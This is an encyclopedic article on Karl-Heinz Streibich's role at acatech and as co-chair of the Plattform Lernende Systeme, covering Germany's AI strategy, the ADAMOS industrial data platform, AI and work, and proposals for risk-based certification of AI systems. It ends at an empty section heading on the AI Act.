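# Karl-Heinz Streibich on German AI strategy and the Plattform Lernende Systeme

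## Streibich's career and the expert network he co-chaired

Karl-Heinz Streibich (born 1952) is a German software executive who advised the German government on artificial intelligence (AI) between 2018 and 2022. From 2003 he ran Software AG, a Darmstadt company whose products link other firms' computer systems. In May 2018 he became a president of acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, which advises government and has one president from science and one from business. After leaving Software AG at the end of July, he also became co-chair of the Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS, "platform for learning systems"), a network of about 200 AI experts that the federal research ministry had founded in 2017.

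Streibich's views were influential mainly because of the positions he held; he was neither a politician nor an AI researcher. While he was at acatech, the federal government adopted its AI strategy in November 2018 and revised it in December 2020, and he co-chaired PLS with the research minister.

### From engineering to acatech

Streibich studied communications engineering in Offenburg and started in 1981 as a software developer at Dow Chemical. He moved to Daimler-Benz in 1989 and rose to deputy head of its IT services company, debis Systemhaus. Between 2000 and 2002 he helped merge debis Systemhaus into T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services arm. At Software AG, his best-known purchase was webMethods, an American maker of networking software, for $546 million in 2007. By 2016 Software AG had more than 4,500 employees and revenues of €872 million.

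Alongside his work at the company, he sat on the executive committee of Bitkom, the association of German digital companies, and took part for several years in the Chancellor's annual IT summit. He joined the supervisory boards of the machine builder Dürr in 2011 and Deutsche Telekom in 2013, and later those of Siemens Healthineers and the reinsurer Munich Re. These positions gave him a broad view of how German companies use software and a stake in many of the questions on which acatech advises.

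Streibich's predecessor as acatech's president from business was Henning Kagermann, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. Under Kagermann, the academy helped launch Industrie 4.0, the German programme for networking machines, products and factories through data. Chancellor Angela Merkel spoke at the handover in Berlin on 8 May 2018. According to acatech's *Angela Merkel pledges to continue the Innovation Dialogues* (2018), she used AI as an example of why government needed expert advice, saying that Germany had once been among the leaders but had fallen behind in putting the technology to wide use. Dieter Spath, the other president, praised Streibich as an early pioneer of Industrie 4.0 who had put many of acatech's concepts into practice at Software AG. Streibich promised pragmatic solutions and a climate in which "society moulds technological progress for the benefit of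 humanity".

### ADAMOS, a shared platform for machine makers

Spath's praise had a recent basis in ADAMOS (Adaptive Manufacturing Open Solutions), a joint venture that Software AG and four manufacturers announced in September 2017, during Streibich's last full year at the company. The manufacturers were DMG MORI, which makes machine tools; Dürr, which builds paint shops and other plant; the optics group ZEISS; and ASM PT, which supplies equipment for electronics production. All five companies took part on equal terms.

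ADAMOS was a platform for the industrial internet of things, in which machines exchange data over a network. It connected the machines in a factory, collected their production data and passed the data to applications for analysis. One application let a factory see early that a machine needed maintenance, order the spare part automatically and plan production around the repair. Others helped keep machines running for more of the day. In *Engel Austria and KARL MAYER new shareholders in the ADAMOS GmbH*, Dürr compared the platform to a computer's operating system, because manufacturers shared the layer that collected data and each built its own digital marketplace on top. Dürr had two marketplaces, LOXEO for customers of its own plant and tapio for customers of its woodworking subsidiary HOMAG. Manufacturers could put their own brand on what the customer saw and run the system in the cloud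 or on servers in the factory.

Companies with their own brands and customers worked together on ADAMOS partly because of cost. The founders argued in DMG MORI's *World market leaders combine strengths in ADAMOS* (2017) that the work needed heavy investment, scarce specialists and a fast pace, and that developing software centrally would save each firm from repeating it. This mattered most to the smaller firms in the trade. Ralf Dieter, Dürr's chief executive, told Hannover Messe in *We're not selling an operating system* (2019) that a large machine builder had a responsibility to help them and pass on its knowledge.

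The other part was fear of depending on an outside software company, which could come between the machine makers and their customers if it owned the layer through which all the machine data flowed. DMG MORI manager Rudzio told the trade site IndustryArena that industrial companies could avoid depending on software companies or large internet businesses only by setting the rules of digital production together. The founders promised machine users control over their data for the same reason.

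Software AG was itself a software company, and the manufacturers dealt with that risk by making it a co-owner with a share no larger than theirs. In the founding announcement, Streibich argued that Software AG brought "industry neutrality", global presence and technology in which it had invested more than a billion euros. He was selling a product, but his reasoning that rivals should share infrastructure so that no outsider controls it is close to what he later advocated for European data and cloud services.

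ADAMOS grew at first. The plastics machinery maker Engel and the textile machinery maker Karl Mayer raised the number of shareholders to seven, and five more engineering firms joined the network by January 2019, as Dürr reported in *ADAMOS IIoT platform is growing* (2019). These accounts come from the owners. Dieter spoke of several hundred thousand machines, but he was counting everything the shareholders had installed at customers' sites rather than the machines that sent data through ADAMOS. The founders had wanted a global standard for the industry, but by June 2019 Dieter was saying that cooperation interested him more than platforms or their business models.

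Streibich kept up the connection after he changed jobs. Dürr listed him as acatech's representative at an ADAMOS promotional day for about 80 engineering and technology firms. He chaired Dürr's supervisory board from 2018 to 2020.

### How PLS works

The research ministry founded PLS in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech and an expert forum on autonomous systems. "Learning systems" are machines, robots and programs that learn to do a task from data, without a programmer spelling out each step. The declared aim was to shape these systems for the benefit of society and to make Germany a leading supplier of them.

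Working groups do most of the platform's work. In Streibich's time there were seven, according to acatech's *Lernende Systeme*. Four dealt with matters common to all uses of AI: the underlying technology and data science; work and human-machine interaction; IT security, privacy, law and ethics; and business models. The other three covered applications in mobility, health care, and "hostile-to-life environments" such as the deep sea or contaminated sites. Members, who are unpaid, discuss a question within their group and write up the results as discussion papers, scenarios, guidelines or recommendations. An office at acatech coordinates the groups, publishes the papers and presents them to the public.

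The ministries for research and economics launched an online map of AI applications in Germany for the government's 2018 digital summit. A year later, the federal government reported that PLS was maintaining and extending the map (Bundesregierung, 2019). By September 2025 it showed 1,260 applications and 331 research institutions.

The steering committee sits above the groups. Streibich chaired it with the research minister, Anja Karliczek. According to *Designing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of society*, a PLS progress report from their time in office, the committee "decides on the strategic and content-related orientation" of the network. A co-chair therefore has a say, with the rest of the committee, in which subjects PLS takes up and where it puts its effort. That authority does not extend to the papers, which the groups write under their own heads. The ministry appoints the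 other committee members. PLS can recommend a rule or a funding programme, but government and parliament make the decision.

PLS describes itself as an "independent broker" of different perspectives. "Broker" is a reasonable description, since trade unionists, employers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers sit in the same groups. acatech's annual report for 2018 similarly described acatech as a moderator between business, science, politics and society. The claim to independence needs qualifying, because PLS depends on public funding, a minister co-chairs it, and her ministry chooses the committee. Of the ten people who sat on the committee beside Karliczek and Streibich, seven came from companies, including Bosch, Continental and Infineon. The other three came from the Fraunhofer research organisation, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Tübingen. None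 came from a trade union or a consumer group. The experts may well write what they think, but government and industry have the larger say in choosing their topics.

In the lobby register of the German federal parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024), acatech lists public project funding and no gift above €20,000 for 2022. These figures cover the whole academy and do not show what PLS costs.

### Streibich's term and PLS since then

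Streibich succeeded Spath as co-chair some time after July 2018. PLS announced in *Change to joint leadership* that he would take on "the remit of business expert" alongside Karliczek. As minister, Karliczek spoke for government policy, while Streibich was there to bring in the experience of companies.

Streibich left in 2022. On 25 March, acatech (2022) announced that its executive board had elected Reinhard Ploss to succeed him as president. Ploss was the outgoing chief executive of the chip maker Infineon and already a member of the PLS steering committee. The role of PLS co-chair came with the presidency, and acatech's *With AI to sustainable growth*, on the PLS progress report for 2022, lists Ploss as co-chair.

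Streibich stayed on as a permanent guest of acatech's executive board and became chairman of the supervisory board of the Mobility Data Space, where companies and public bodies exchange traffic and vehicle data under common rules while each keeps control of its own. The academy's managing director, Manfred Rauhmeier, credited him with bringing the partners together. Streibich called the project "a blueprint for creating other data spaces" but added that each new one would need its own coalition.

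Ploss did not stay long. Thomas Weber and Jan Wörner signed acatech's annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2022*, as presidents. Wörner later co-chaired the PLS with the minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger. The current co-chairs are Dorothee Bär, research minister since May 2025, and Claudia Eckert, who succeeded Wörner on 1 July 2025 (PLS, 2025). Eckert, a professor of computer security, had belonged to the PLS group on security, law and ethics since 2017. She is acatech's president from science. The president from business since April 2026 is the former Siemens manager Siegfried Russwurm (acatech, 2026). He does not hold the PLS co-chair that Streibich once held as business expert.

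PLS still runs in much the same form as when Streibich co-chaired it. Its third progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten* ("shaping AI responsibly"), covers 2024 to mid-2025 and again lists about 200 members in seven groups. A group on robots that can learn has replaced the one on hostile environments, and most groups now work on generative AI, which produces text or images. Recent papers deal with AI in the courts, drug development, and how the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, affects medical devices.

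The steering committee held its 17th meeting in Berlin on 22 June 2026. PLS (2026) reported that the members discussed the government's new AI roadmap, which has 25 milestones and a goal of generating a tenth of German economic output with AI by 2030. They also heard talks on Germany's weak private investment in AI and on the security risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. They heard that few small and medium-sized firms used AI on a large scale, although such firms account for almost half of German output. Merkel had similarly complained about slow adoption when Streibich took office eight years earlier.

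### Three kinds of evidence for his views

Streibich's views on AI have to be pieced together from texts to which he contributed in very different degrees. The best evidence is the speeches, interviews, guest articles, forewords and press release statements under his own name. Even these need some caution, because a president has an office that prepares texts for him. According to his foreword to the PLS progress report, new technologies only become relevant if people can weigh their opportunities and risks. Nearly the same sentences appear as a quotation from him in a press release on idw, a German science news service, announcing a PLS paper on data and resilience. In the English foreword, people should be able to accept and shape AI; in the press release, they should also be able to reject it, knowing the facts. Both versions carry his name, so he must be assumed to have approved them,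 but a single word in such a text is weak evidence of what he thinks.

The papers Streibich signed with others come next, above all the 2021 paper on digital sovereignty. A co-author is responsible for the whole argument, so it is fair to hold him to its main claims and recommendations. The signatures do not show which co-author proposed a given idea or who gave way on what.

Papers by PLS working groups and acatech projects from the years when he presided over them are the most plentiful evidence of his views but also the weakest, because others wrote them. They include most of the detailed work on certifying AI systems. He helped set the groups' direction and publicly supported their results, but a proposal in these papers counts as his own view only where he also made it in his own words.

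## Germany's AI strategy, industrial AI and work

### The strategy of November 2018

The federal cabinet adopted the AI strategy on 15 November 2018. The government planned to spend €3 billion on promoting AI. It hoped to make "AI made in Germany" a mark of quality for responsible systems and to narrow the gap with foreign competitors.

According to PLS's *The German federal government's AI strategy*, a press release from the day the government finalised the strategy, the government intended to fund research on IT security and on ways to monitor and retrace the decisions of AI systems. It also intended to train workers to use learning systems, pay for a public debate about the role of AI in Germany, and fund 100 new AI professorships at German universities.

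Several measures concerned data, because learning systems need many examples. Data sharing between competitors can conflict with competition law, so the government promised to ensure that the law allowed data partnerships. Public authorities would open their data to researchers and developers. Because health care data are sensitive, the government would promote ways to anonymize them.

Nineteen of the roughly 140 experts in the six specialist forums that advised the government on the strategy were PLS members. PLS called this a major contribution but did not say which measures came from its members. Streibich had been co-chair for a few months at most.

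His comment in the press release dealt mainly with data. He said the strategy "rightly demands that data pools are formed", and added that patients would share their information only if they were certain that it was secure and that medical AI would benefit their health. His foreword to the PLS progress report, written during the pandemic, contains nearly the same sentence about patients.

In November 2019, the German federal government listed its first steps. The economics ministry had started a programme of "Reallabore", settings where companies can test new technology under real conditions. Its innovation programme for smaller firms had brought together more than 250 advisers and intermediaries for a conference on AI.

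### The update of December 2020

In June 2020 the governing coalition agreed on a pandemic economic package that included another €2 billion for AI. This raised the planned total from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025, as the German Federal Government (2020) confirmed in its updated strategy that December. The extra money was meant for supercomputers, opening up data that researchers had been unable to access, and linking research centres with companies in their regions. The government was still drafting the plan for dividing the €2 billion when the cabinet adopted the update.

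The update gave more weight to fighting pandemics, protecting the climate and cooperating within Europe. The government had again consulted experts, this time in seven forums, including one on Industrie 4.0. It now planned a network of at least twelve research centres and "application hubs", built around six existing centres. It offered permanent funding to the five university centres among those six if they passed a scientific evaluation. It also reaffirmed its goal of 100 professorships, some of them at universities of applied sciences, which work closely with smaller companies. German companies needed more AI specialists. In 2019, 43% of the AI jobs they tried to fill stayed vacant.

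Business use of AI was the weak point. Only about 6% of German companies used it, according to a study that the government cited. Products and services containing AI brought in almost €60 billion in 2019, about 1% of all companies' turnover.

The government gave PLS a modest role in the update, with no say over spending. PLS would continue its existing work and help the government prepare detailed examples of useful AI that might encourage other firms to follow.

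On the day of the cabinet decision, Achim Berg, president of the digital association Bitkom, welcomed the signal but said that the update lacked clear priorities. He argued that its many projects had no targets, so nobody could later measure the strategy's success or correct its course. Bitkom (2020) wanted the next government to revise the strategy again, connect the scattered funding programmes and concentrate on getting AI into companies and public offices. It also opposed a separate law on AI.

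The government's case has to come from the update, which it wrote before Berg spoke. In it, the government said it was collecting indicators on AI in companies and universities, on scientific publications and on public opinion, and would use them to adjust its measures. An "AI Observatory" would add indicators on work and society in 2021. This answers part of the criticism, since a government that collects such figures can notice failure. But indicators are not targets, and the government's main numerical commitments were for money, professorships and research centres, which are inputs. In the chapter on business use, it promised an increase from 6% without saying how large.

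In a discussion of responsibility in supply chains, Streibich made the related complaint that performance indicators often record effort, while the effect is "the measure of all things". He did not apply this point to the AI strategy, but Berg's objection follows from it.

### The argument from industrial data

Streibich's most ambitious early text on AI policy is the foreword to acatech's *Jahresbericht 2018* (2019), which both presidents, Spath and Streibich, signed jointly in March 2019. They wanted Germany and Europe to lead in applying AI instead of chasing pioneers from overseas. They saw the central question as who would develop the operating system for the platform economy, in which companies do business through shared digital marketplaces and services. They believed that whoever did so would determine the business models. Dürr had already compared ADAMOS to an operating system.

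They proposed a European "Open Data Space Community", a network in which companies would exchange data under common rules before competing on products. They wrote that Germany could then produce global digital champions by combining its industrial strengths with platforms and AI "Made in Germany".

The economic reasoning behind this proposal comes from several texts, not all of them by Streibich. It begins with consumer data. Online shops, streaming services and social networks record what people buy, hear and read, and use AI to recommend more of it. American and Chinese firms profit most from this business, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Industrie*, an acatech introduction to industrial AI whose foreword Streibich signed with three colleagues. The text also credits the United States, and increasingly China, with a large lead in the basic tools of AI.

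Industry looked more promising, because the consumer platforms had not collected the data that machines produce. Factories generate readings on wear, temperature and faults, and many German companies had not yet made much use of them. The government shared this hope, writing in the 2020 update that Germany and Europe could create the world's largest data space for machinery, operational and mobility data.

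AI needs expert knowledge as well as data, and German engineers can supply it. Wolfgang Wahlster of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence explained in the PLS progress report that people combine what they learn from data with what they already know. Researchers were therefore trying to build systems that join statistical learning to existing models of a subject. A company that has made presses or turbines for decades has such expert knowledge, which acatech's experts called the "true gold". The experts also pointed to Germany's well-trained technicians and to estimates that 1,200 to 1,500 German companies lead the world market in their field.

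The next step is to pool data. Tanja Rückert, a Bosch manager on the PLS steering committee, observed in the same interview that developers have millions of pictures of cars but few of construction machinery, so systems for road traffic learn too little about unusual vehicles. Factories have a similar difficulty, since a particular fault may occur at one plant only once in several years, but a hundred plants together might have enough cases to train a system that predicts it. PLS experts made a similar recommendation in a 2020 position paper, calling for open European data spaces and for networks in which companies use data to develop new business models together, according to acatech's *Sustainable with AI*.

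Streibich argued for a larger European home market in *Wir brauchen die Aufklärung 2.0* ("we need Enlightenment 2.0"), an interview with bdvb aktuell, the magazine of a German association of economists. The association's file dates from 2022, but the interview probably took place in 2020, since the speakers discuss how to avoid a second shutdown. Streibich said that Google and Facebook had grown so large because of their home market, while Software AG had needed 24 payroll systems for 26 European countries. He wanted a single economic area in which European companies worth 40 to 80 billion could grow to between 300 and 600 billion, and he thought this would justify Germany paying the EU another hundred billion a year. Buxmann (2021) also published an interview with Streibich on AI in the journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering*.

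The argument gives a reason why a country without large consumer platforms might still do well in AI, but it has two weak points. First, companies may not want to pool their data, because production data can show a rival how much a factory makes and how. In their foreword, the presidents promised common rules but did not say how the members would share the gains. Second, machine data are less uniform than clicks on a website, and records from a paint shop are of little use to a maker of knitting machines. Pooling is therefore most useful among companies with similar machines, and these companies are often competitors.

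In its progress report, PLS described all existing AI as limited to narrow tasks such as recognising speech or images. If every task needs its own system, whoever holds the data for that task is in a strong position. General-purpose language models have since weakened this assumption, because a company can now use one model to answer customers' questions and draft advertisements without supplying any training data of its own.

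### Work and skills

Streibich's statements on work were broader and less precise than those on data. In the bdvb interview, he warned that people risked degenerating as technology relieved them of more and more effort. He said that they had already lost physical strength, that specialisation had narrowed their minds, and that technology would soon understand and decide considerably more than they did. He concluded that society needed a second Enlightenment to settle people's relationship with technology, as the first had changed how they dealt with one another. He considered debates on the ethics of AI important for this reason, but said Europeans should not merely talk while others developed the technology.

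He gave no forecast of how many jobs AI would create or destroy. On skills, he attacked German schools, arguing that teachers had too much freedom and that standards varied enormously as a result. He said an education system using the methods of "the century before last" stood no chance in an economy that demanded efficiency. He gave no evidence for this and did not explain what pupils should learn instead.

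The foreword he signed for acatech's introduction to industrial AI is much more reassuring than the interview. In it, AI supports employees, for instance by helping them develop products or avoid interruptions for maintenance, and succeeds only if society accepts it. Three other people also signed the foreword, which was meant to win over cautious readers, so the interview is probably closer to his own thinking. The two are consistent if the foreword describes AI as it was and the interview describes what he expected, but he did not draw that distinction himself.

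In its paper on skills, the PLS working group on work and human-machine interaction judged AI by its effect on a person's job. A well-planned system takes over routine tasks, assists with harder ones, and leaves work from which people can still learn and gain experience. The group regarded early training as a central challenge, because employees need to understand a system before it changes their work. In a summary paper, the group added that AI could itself help with training, for example by adapting lessons to the individual learner. It noted that this raises data protection questions, since such a system must record how people learn.

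To show how these criteria work, acatech's introduction gives a simplified example of a furniture maker designing a new wooden chair. The designers enter a few requirements, such as four legs and a maximum weight of seven kilograms, and a program produces thousands of proposals within seconds. The designers choose from these and develop them. Elsewhere in the company, sensors measure the wood's density, moisture and grain, which the human eye can barely judge, and a program sorts the pieces to reduce waste.

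The design program meets the group's criteria fairly well, because the designers keep the interesting decisions. The sorting program is harder to judge. It saves wood, but workers who used to assess each piece by eye could lose the task that taught them their trade, and acatech did not discuss what would happen to them.

Companies have been slow to provide the training that the PLS group considered so important. In a survey of 604 companies with at least 20 employees, reported in Bitkom's *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), 43% offered no AI training and only 8% offered it to everyone. Two thirds expected AI to leave the number of their employees unchanged. A fifth expected cuts, averaging 7% of staff, and this rose to 28% among companies already using AI. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (2026), the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger,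 predicted strong growth from AI but warned that it could make starting a career harder for young people. AI assistance with routine work, which the PLS group welcomed, may be part of the reason, since beginners often learn a job by doing its routine tasks.

### German companies and AI policy in 2025 and 2026

AI has spread quickly in German companies since the 2020 update. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, 36% of companies used it, up from 20% a year earlier. Bitkom (2026) reported 41% in March 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. The differing figures for 2025 (36% and 17%) suggest that the two survey series are not strictly comparable, but both show a steep rise.

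Smaller businesses lower the average. IAB, the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, also counts establishments with fewer than 20 employees and asks only about generative AI. Its *Generative KI in deutschen Betrieben* (2026) put the share of establishments using generative AI in 2025 at 24%, with another 9% planning to use it.

Where companies use AI matters more for the industrial-data argument. Of the users in Bitkom's 2025 survey, 88% used it in contact with customers and 57% in marketing and communication. Only 20% used it in production, or about 7% of all the companies surveyed. The survey includes service firms with no production line, so the share among manufacturers must be higher. But IAB's *Verbreitung von KI nach Betriebsgröße, Betriebsalter und Branchen* (2026) also reports limited use in manufacturing, where 21% of establishments used generative AI, compared with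 59% in information and communication and 50% in finance and insurance. This figure also understates manufacturers' use of AI, because generative AI excludes many older factory applications, such as programs that predict when a machine will fail. Even so, AI has so far spread mainly through office work, which requires little machine data.

A shortage of data was also a smaller obstacle than the argument for pooling data suggests. In the Bitkom survey, 24% of companies said they lacked data for AI, while 53% reported legal uncertainty and 53% a lack of technical knowledge. However, companies may notice a lack of data only once they attempt something ambitious, and 45% wanted the government to improve access to data. KfW (2026), the state development bank, found that AI use in small and medium-sized firms depended less on size or industry than on whether a firm did research and had a strategy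 for going digital. Among firms that did research continuously, 38% used AI. The bank concluded that firms need good data, computing power and know-how together. This supports Streibich's interest in data, but pooling it would meet only part of what firms need.

The best recent evidence for the argument comes from *Der Deutschland Case* (2026) by eco, the German internet industry association. eco estimates that German companies earn more than €120 billion from product innovations that use AI, about twice the government's figure for 2019, although the two estimates may not cover the same things. More than half of the companies using AI adapt existing models to their own purposes. eco credits this to German machinery, engineering skill and specialised medium-sized firms, much as acatech had done. As an industry association, eco has reason to present its members' prospects favourably, but the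 adaptation of models is a concrete sign that industrial knowledge gives companies something to add.

Most of the models come from abroad. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) reported that American providers were extending their lead in German companies, while Chinese models were hardly used. A year earlier, 93% of companies had told Bitkom that they would prefer a German provider. Ralf Wintergerst, Bitkom's president, said then that Germany must not settle for merely using AI. His warning bears directly on the question of the operating system that Spath and Streibich had raised in 2019, because German companies can lead in applying AI and still depend on an American company for the underlying technology.

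The federal government now appears to accept part of that position. In August 2026 it set the goal of making Germany number three in AI, and the news report *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026) concluded that it had apparently given up on reaching the very top. The government is relying heavily on industry. That month the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, spoke of AI that would let machines work more independently and warned that Germany must not throw the opportunity away, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Reiche sieht Potenzial für KI in der deutschen Industrie* (2026). In November she called the combination of German industry and AI a "mega-chance", according to Euronews' *Wirtschaftsministerin* (2026).

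The government has also become more specific about results. Gerke (2026) reports in *Weniger reden, mehr machen* that the government promised at the digital summit in November to speed up the use of AI in business considerably. Its AI roadmap sets milestones and an output goal for 2030, the kind of targets Berg had asked for in 2020.

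## Public trust and the certification of AI systems

### Streibich's argument about trust

Streibich discussed public trust in two short texts from 2020, his foreword to the PLS progress report and a statement in PLS's *Securing the future with AI*, a position paper on the lessons of the pandemic. He argued that people must understand a technology's opportunities and risks before they can accept, shape or knowingly refuse it. In his view, trust grows out of this understanding, and the benefits of AI depend on trust. He therefore wanted a balanced public debate to begin while a technology was still taking shape.

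In his example, AI can improve medical diagnosis only if patients share their data, and they do so only if they consider it safe and useful, as he had said in 2018. Distrust therefore not only slows sales but also deprives the system of data, so even patients who trust it get worse diagnoses.

The example supports the link between trust and benefit better than the link between understanding and trust. The patients want assurance about two particular things, and learning how neural networks work would assure them of neither. Someone who understands the system well may still refuse it because the hospital has lost data before, and most passengers trust a lift without knowing how its brakes work.

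The position paper, which was mainly about resilience (the ability to prepare for shocks, withstand them and recover), contains an example of acceptance that came from need rather than understanding. PLS observed that the pandemic was changing how people assessed technology. Robots that fetch things for nurses could suddenly seem helpful because they reduced contact between people. This is weak evidence, since PLS cited no survey.

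Streibich called understanding a prerequisite for trust but did not promise that it would be enough, and he accepted that people might understand AI and still refuse it. He did not explain how society would obtain the benefits of AI if a well-informed public chose to use less of it.

In the same position paper, Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, distinguished between whether an AI system is trustworthy and whether people actually trust it. A system is trustworthy if it is safe, transparent and ethically sound, and its users also need to know its limits. The first duty therefore falls on the makers of AI, who have to build something that deserves trust. Patients cannot inspect a diagnostic program themselves, so somebody has to do it for them, and PLS experts proposed certification for this purpose.

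### The case for certification

*Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* ("certification of AI systems"), a discussion paper published in April 2020 by Jessica Heesen and her co-authors, argued for independent checks on AI. Heesen, a media ethicist at Tübingen, helped lead the PLS group on security, law and ethics. The authors interviewed experts from companies and research institutes that took part in PLS, but the paper gave their own opinion, not the position of PLS.

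They argued that AI needs new kinds of checks because it differs from ordinary software. A learning system bases its answers on statistical patterns, often cannot show how it reached them, and may change as it takes in new data. Even if its developers stop updating it, the world can change until those patterns no longer hold.

Buyers rarely have the expertise to judge AI systems. Certificates could let them compare products, and clear rules could settle who pays for damage. Developers would benefit too, since they have little reason to create a product that nobody trusts enough to use. The promise of legal certainty still matters, because many companies in Bitkom's 2025 survey complained of legal uncertainty.

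The discussion paper also described how certification could do harm. Its fixed costs weigh more heavily on a start-up than on a large company and could keep small firms out of the market. An uncertified product might be cheaper, quicker to launch and still good. In acatech's *Certification of AI Systems* (2020), Heesen called for certification that follows ethical principles but also "avoids over-regulation and promotes innovation". The discussion paper ended with nine open questions, including when to certify a system and who should do it.

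### Which systems need a certificate

A longer white paper with the same title followed in late 2020. In it, Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and other co-authors proposed to decide by "criticality". This depends on what people use a system for, so the same software can be harmless in one use and critical in another.

The paper treats a system's criticality as high when it could do great harm and people have little choice in whether or how they use it. The harm may be to life, the environment or rights such as privacy and fair treatment. The assessment also covers how likely the harm is, how long it would last and whether anyone could contain it. Connections to other systems often make the harm worse because faults can spread. People have more choice if they can avoid the system, change its settings or switch to another product.

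Assessors have to weigh these points in each case, and a danger to life counts heavily even where people can step in. A robot vacuum cleaner works without supervision but is usually harmless. It becomes more critical if it collects data about the household and sends it to the manufacturer.

The state intervenes more as criticality rises:

| Criticality | Required check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None, though companies may volunteer | Spam filter, plagiarism detection |
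| Moderate | Company declares that it meets set rules | None given |
| High | Certificate from an accredited independent body | Allocation of university places |
| Higher | Certificate from a state body | Credit scoring by companies with great market power |
| Very high | Official licence | Self-driving cars |
| Highest | Ban or restriction | Remote biometric identification |

If a spam filter fails, its user misses a message or has to delete some junk. The user can look in the spam folder, turn the filter off or change provider. Both the harm and the loss of choice are small, so the filter needs no certificate.

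A program that allocates university places can keep applicants out of the course they wanted, and a bias in it can disadvantage a whole group for years. Applicants cannot adjust the program or apply through a different one. Heesen and colleagues therefore include it among the systems that need a certificate. They gave both results without working through the steps, but these follow from their criteria.

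Cases in between are harder, and the authors set no thresholds for them. They wanted the state to set them after research on many cases and a public debate. Until then, a company with a program for sorting job applications could not tell from the scheme which check it would need.

### Criteria and repeated checks

Every certified system would have to meet six minimum criteria:

- Others can trace its decisions and establish who is responsible for them.
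- It works safely and reliably.
- It avoids unintended harm to people, the environment and other systems.
- It treats people fairly.
- It protects their privacy.
- People know that they are dealing with AI and what part humans play in the decision.

Companies could go further and earn a "certification plus" by meeting voluntary criteria on open interfaces, ease of use, sustainability and clear labelling of the system's limits.

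To test the university program for fairness, an inspector would look for discriminatory features in the data and check whether the program's predictions are "well calibrated". If a well-calibrated program gives a group of applicants an 80% chance of finishing their degree, about 80 out of every 100 will finish. Calibration shows that the predictions are accurate, but not that the decisions based on them are fair. A program may correctly predict that poorer students drop out more often and turn them away for that reason. Inspectors could also examine how a company develops its systems, for instance whether it has internal controls against discrimination.

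Accredited independent bodies would issue most certificates. The suggested bodies were TÜV, the German technical inspection organisation, for functional safety and the Federal Office for Information Security for IT security. These bodies would need new tools and help from research institutes. In November 2020, hardly any recognised AI standards were precise enough to base a certificate on.

An AI system that keeps learning may soon differ from the version that was certified. The authors propose certifying it before it goes on sale and again at regular intervals, much as cars in Germany are inspected. An inspector could keep a frozen copy of an earlier version and compare it with the current one. The intervals could become longer if the system caused no trouble, or if its maker proved that further learning could not make it less safe. If one part changed, such as a car's pedestrian detection,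 inspectors might recertify only that part, but they would have to consider how it works with the rest of the system.

### An advantage over American and Chinese suppliers

The PLS steering committee discussed certification in May 2020, at a meeting that Streibich and Karliczek chaired. According to acatech's *Strengthening the resilience of our economy and society* (2020), the committee concluded that certified AI "could become an important competitive factor" against providers from the United States or China. The members also decided there to write the position paper, which makes a similar claim for trustworthy AI. As co-chair, Streibich shares responsibility for the conclusion, but neither of his two texts on trust mentions certificates.

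Heesen and her co-authors had explained the reasoning a month earlier. A brand "AI made in Europe" with known criteria would distinguish European products and raise their value. If customers elsewhere began to demand the same qualities, foreign suppliers would have to adapt. Reinhard Ploss, who later succeeded Streibich at acatech, was more confident, predicting in the position paper that the ability to certify AI would become "a significant differentiating factor".

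The advantage depends on customers choosing certified products, and the discussion paper acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether they would. There is some reason for doubt, because most German companies had told Bitkom that they would prefer a German provider, yet the lead of American providers has grown. That preference was about a supplier's origin, not certificates, but the case shows how little a stated preference may count when companies buy.

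The advantage also depends on foreign suppliers not having certificates, which is unlikely if certificates help to sell products. A large American company can pay for certification more easily than a German start-up can, and European suppliers lose the advantage once American products have the same certificate. Certification could still give Europe safer products, but the economic argument for it is weaker than the safety argument.

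### Why AI is hard to certify

In October 2020, Leonie Beining of the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank on technology and society, published *Vertrauenswürdige KI durch Standards* ("trustworthy AI through standards"). Beining (2020) doubted whether the existing system of standards and certificates could cope with AI.

Anyone can check whether a sheet of A4 paper measures 210 by 297 millimetres, and the result holds everywhere. AI has no comparable general measure of quality, because its performance depends on the data it receives. A program may recognise the edges of a road almost perfectly in sunshine but fail completely in the rain, so a certificate based on sunny pictures would mislead drivers in wet weather. Beining asked whether inspectors could ever find suitable test data, or whether certificates would have to be limited to very narrow uses.

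Official standards take several years to write, while AI changes quickly. Companies dominate the work because few researchers or civil society groups have the money, time and technical knowledge to take part. European rules let many manufacturers declare for themselves that a product meets the requirements. National authorities are supposed to catch false declarations but lack the resources to do it well. Beining also doubted that engineers could turn a contested value such as fairness into a clear technical requirement.

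The PLS white paper met some of these objections. Heesen and colleagues assessed each system in its context, wanted repeated checks and proposed consulting citizens and interest groups. However, they offered no general measure of quality and left that to further research.

The white paper's plan would also be expensive, since thorough and repeated checks need skilled inspectors. To avoid overregulation, the white paper proposed requiring certificates only for critical systems. This keeps costs down, but the public has to rely on the manufacturer's word for all other systems. How far certification should go depends largely on where the state sets the thresholds, which the white paper left open.

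### The risks these texts cover

The PLS texts deal mainly with harm AI can cause in ordinary use. The progress report names data protection, liability and transparency, and the certification papers add IT security, malfunctions and discrimination. PLS classed all AI feasible in 2020 as narrow, or "weak AI".

One of the certification criteria concerns human control. Inspectors would ask whether people can safely stop a process that an AI system is running, as a precaution against malfunction, like the emergency stop on a machine. In his two texts on trust, Streibich names the security of personal data as a specific concern and mentions neither more advanced AI nor a loss of human control.

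The assumption of narrow AI also affects the certification scheme. An inspector can judge the criticality of a program that only allocates university places. But a general-purpose language model may answer patients' questions in one office and sort job applications in another, and its developer cannot foresee every use. The white paper's approach would require a separate assessment for each use.

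### The AI Act at the end of 2026

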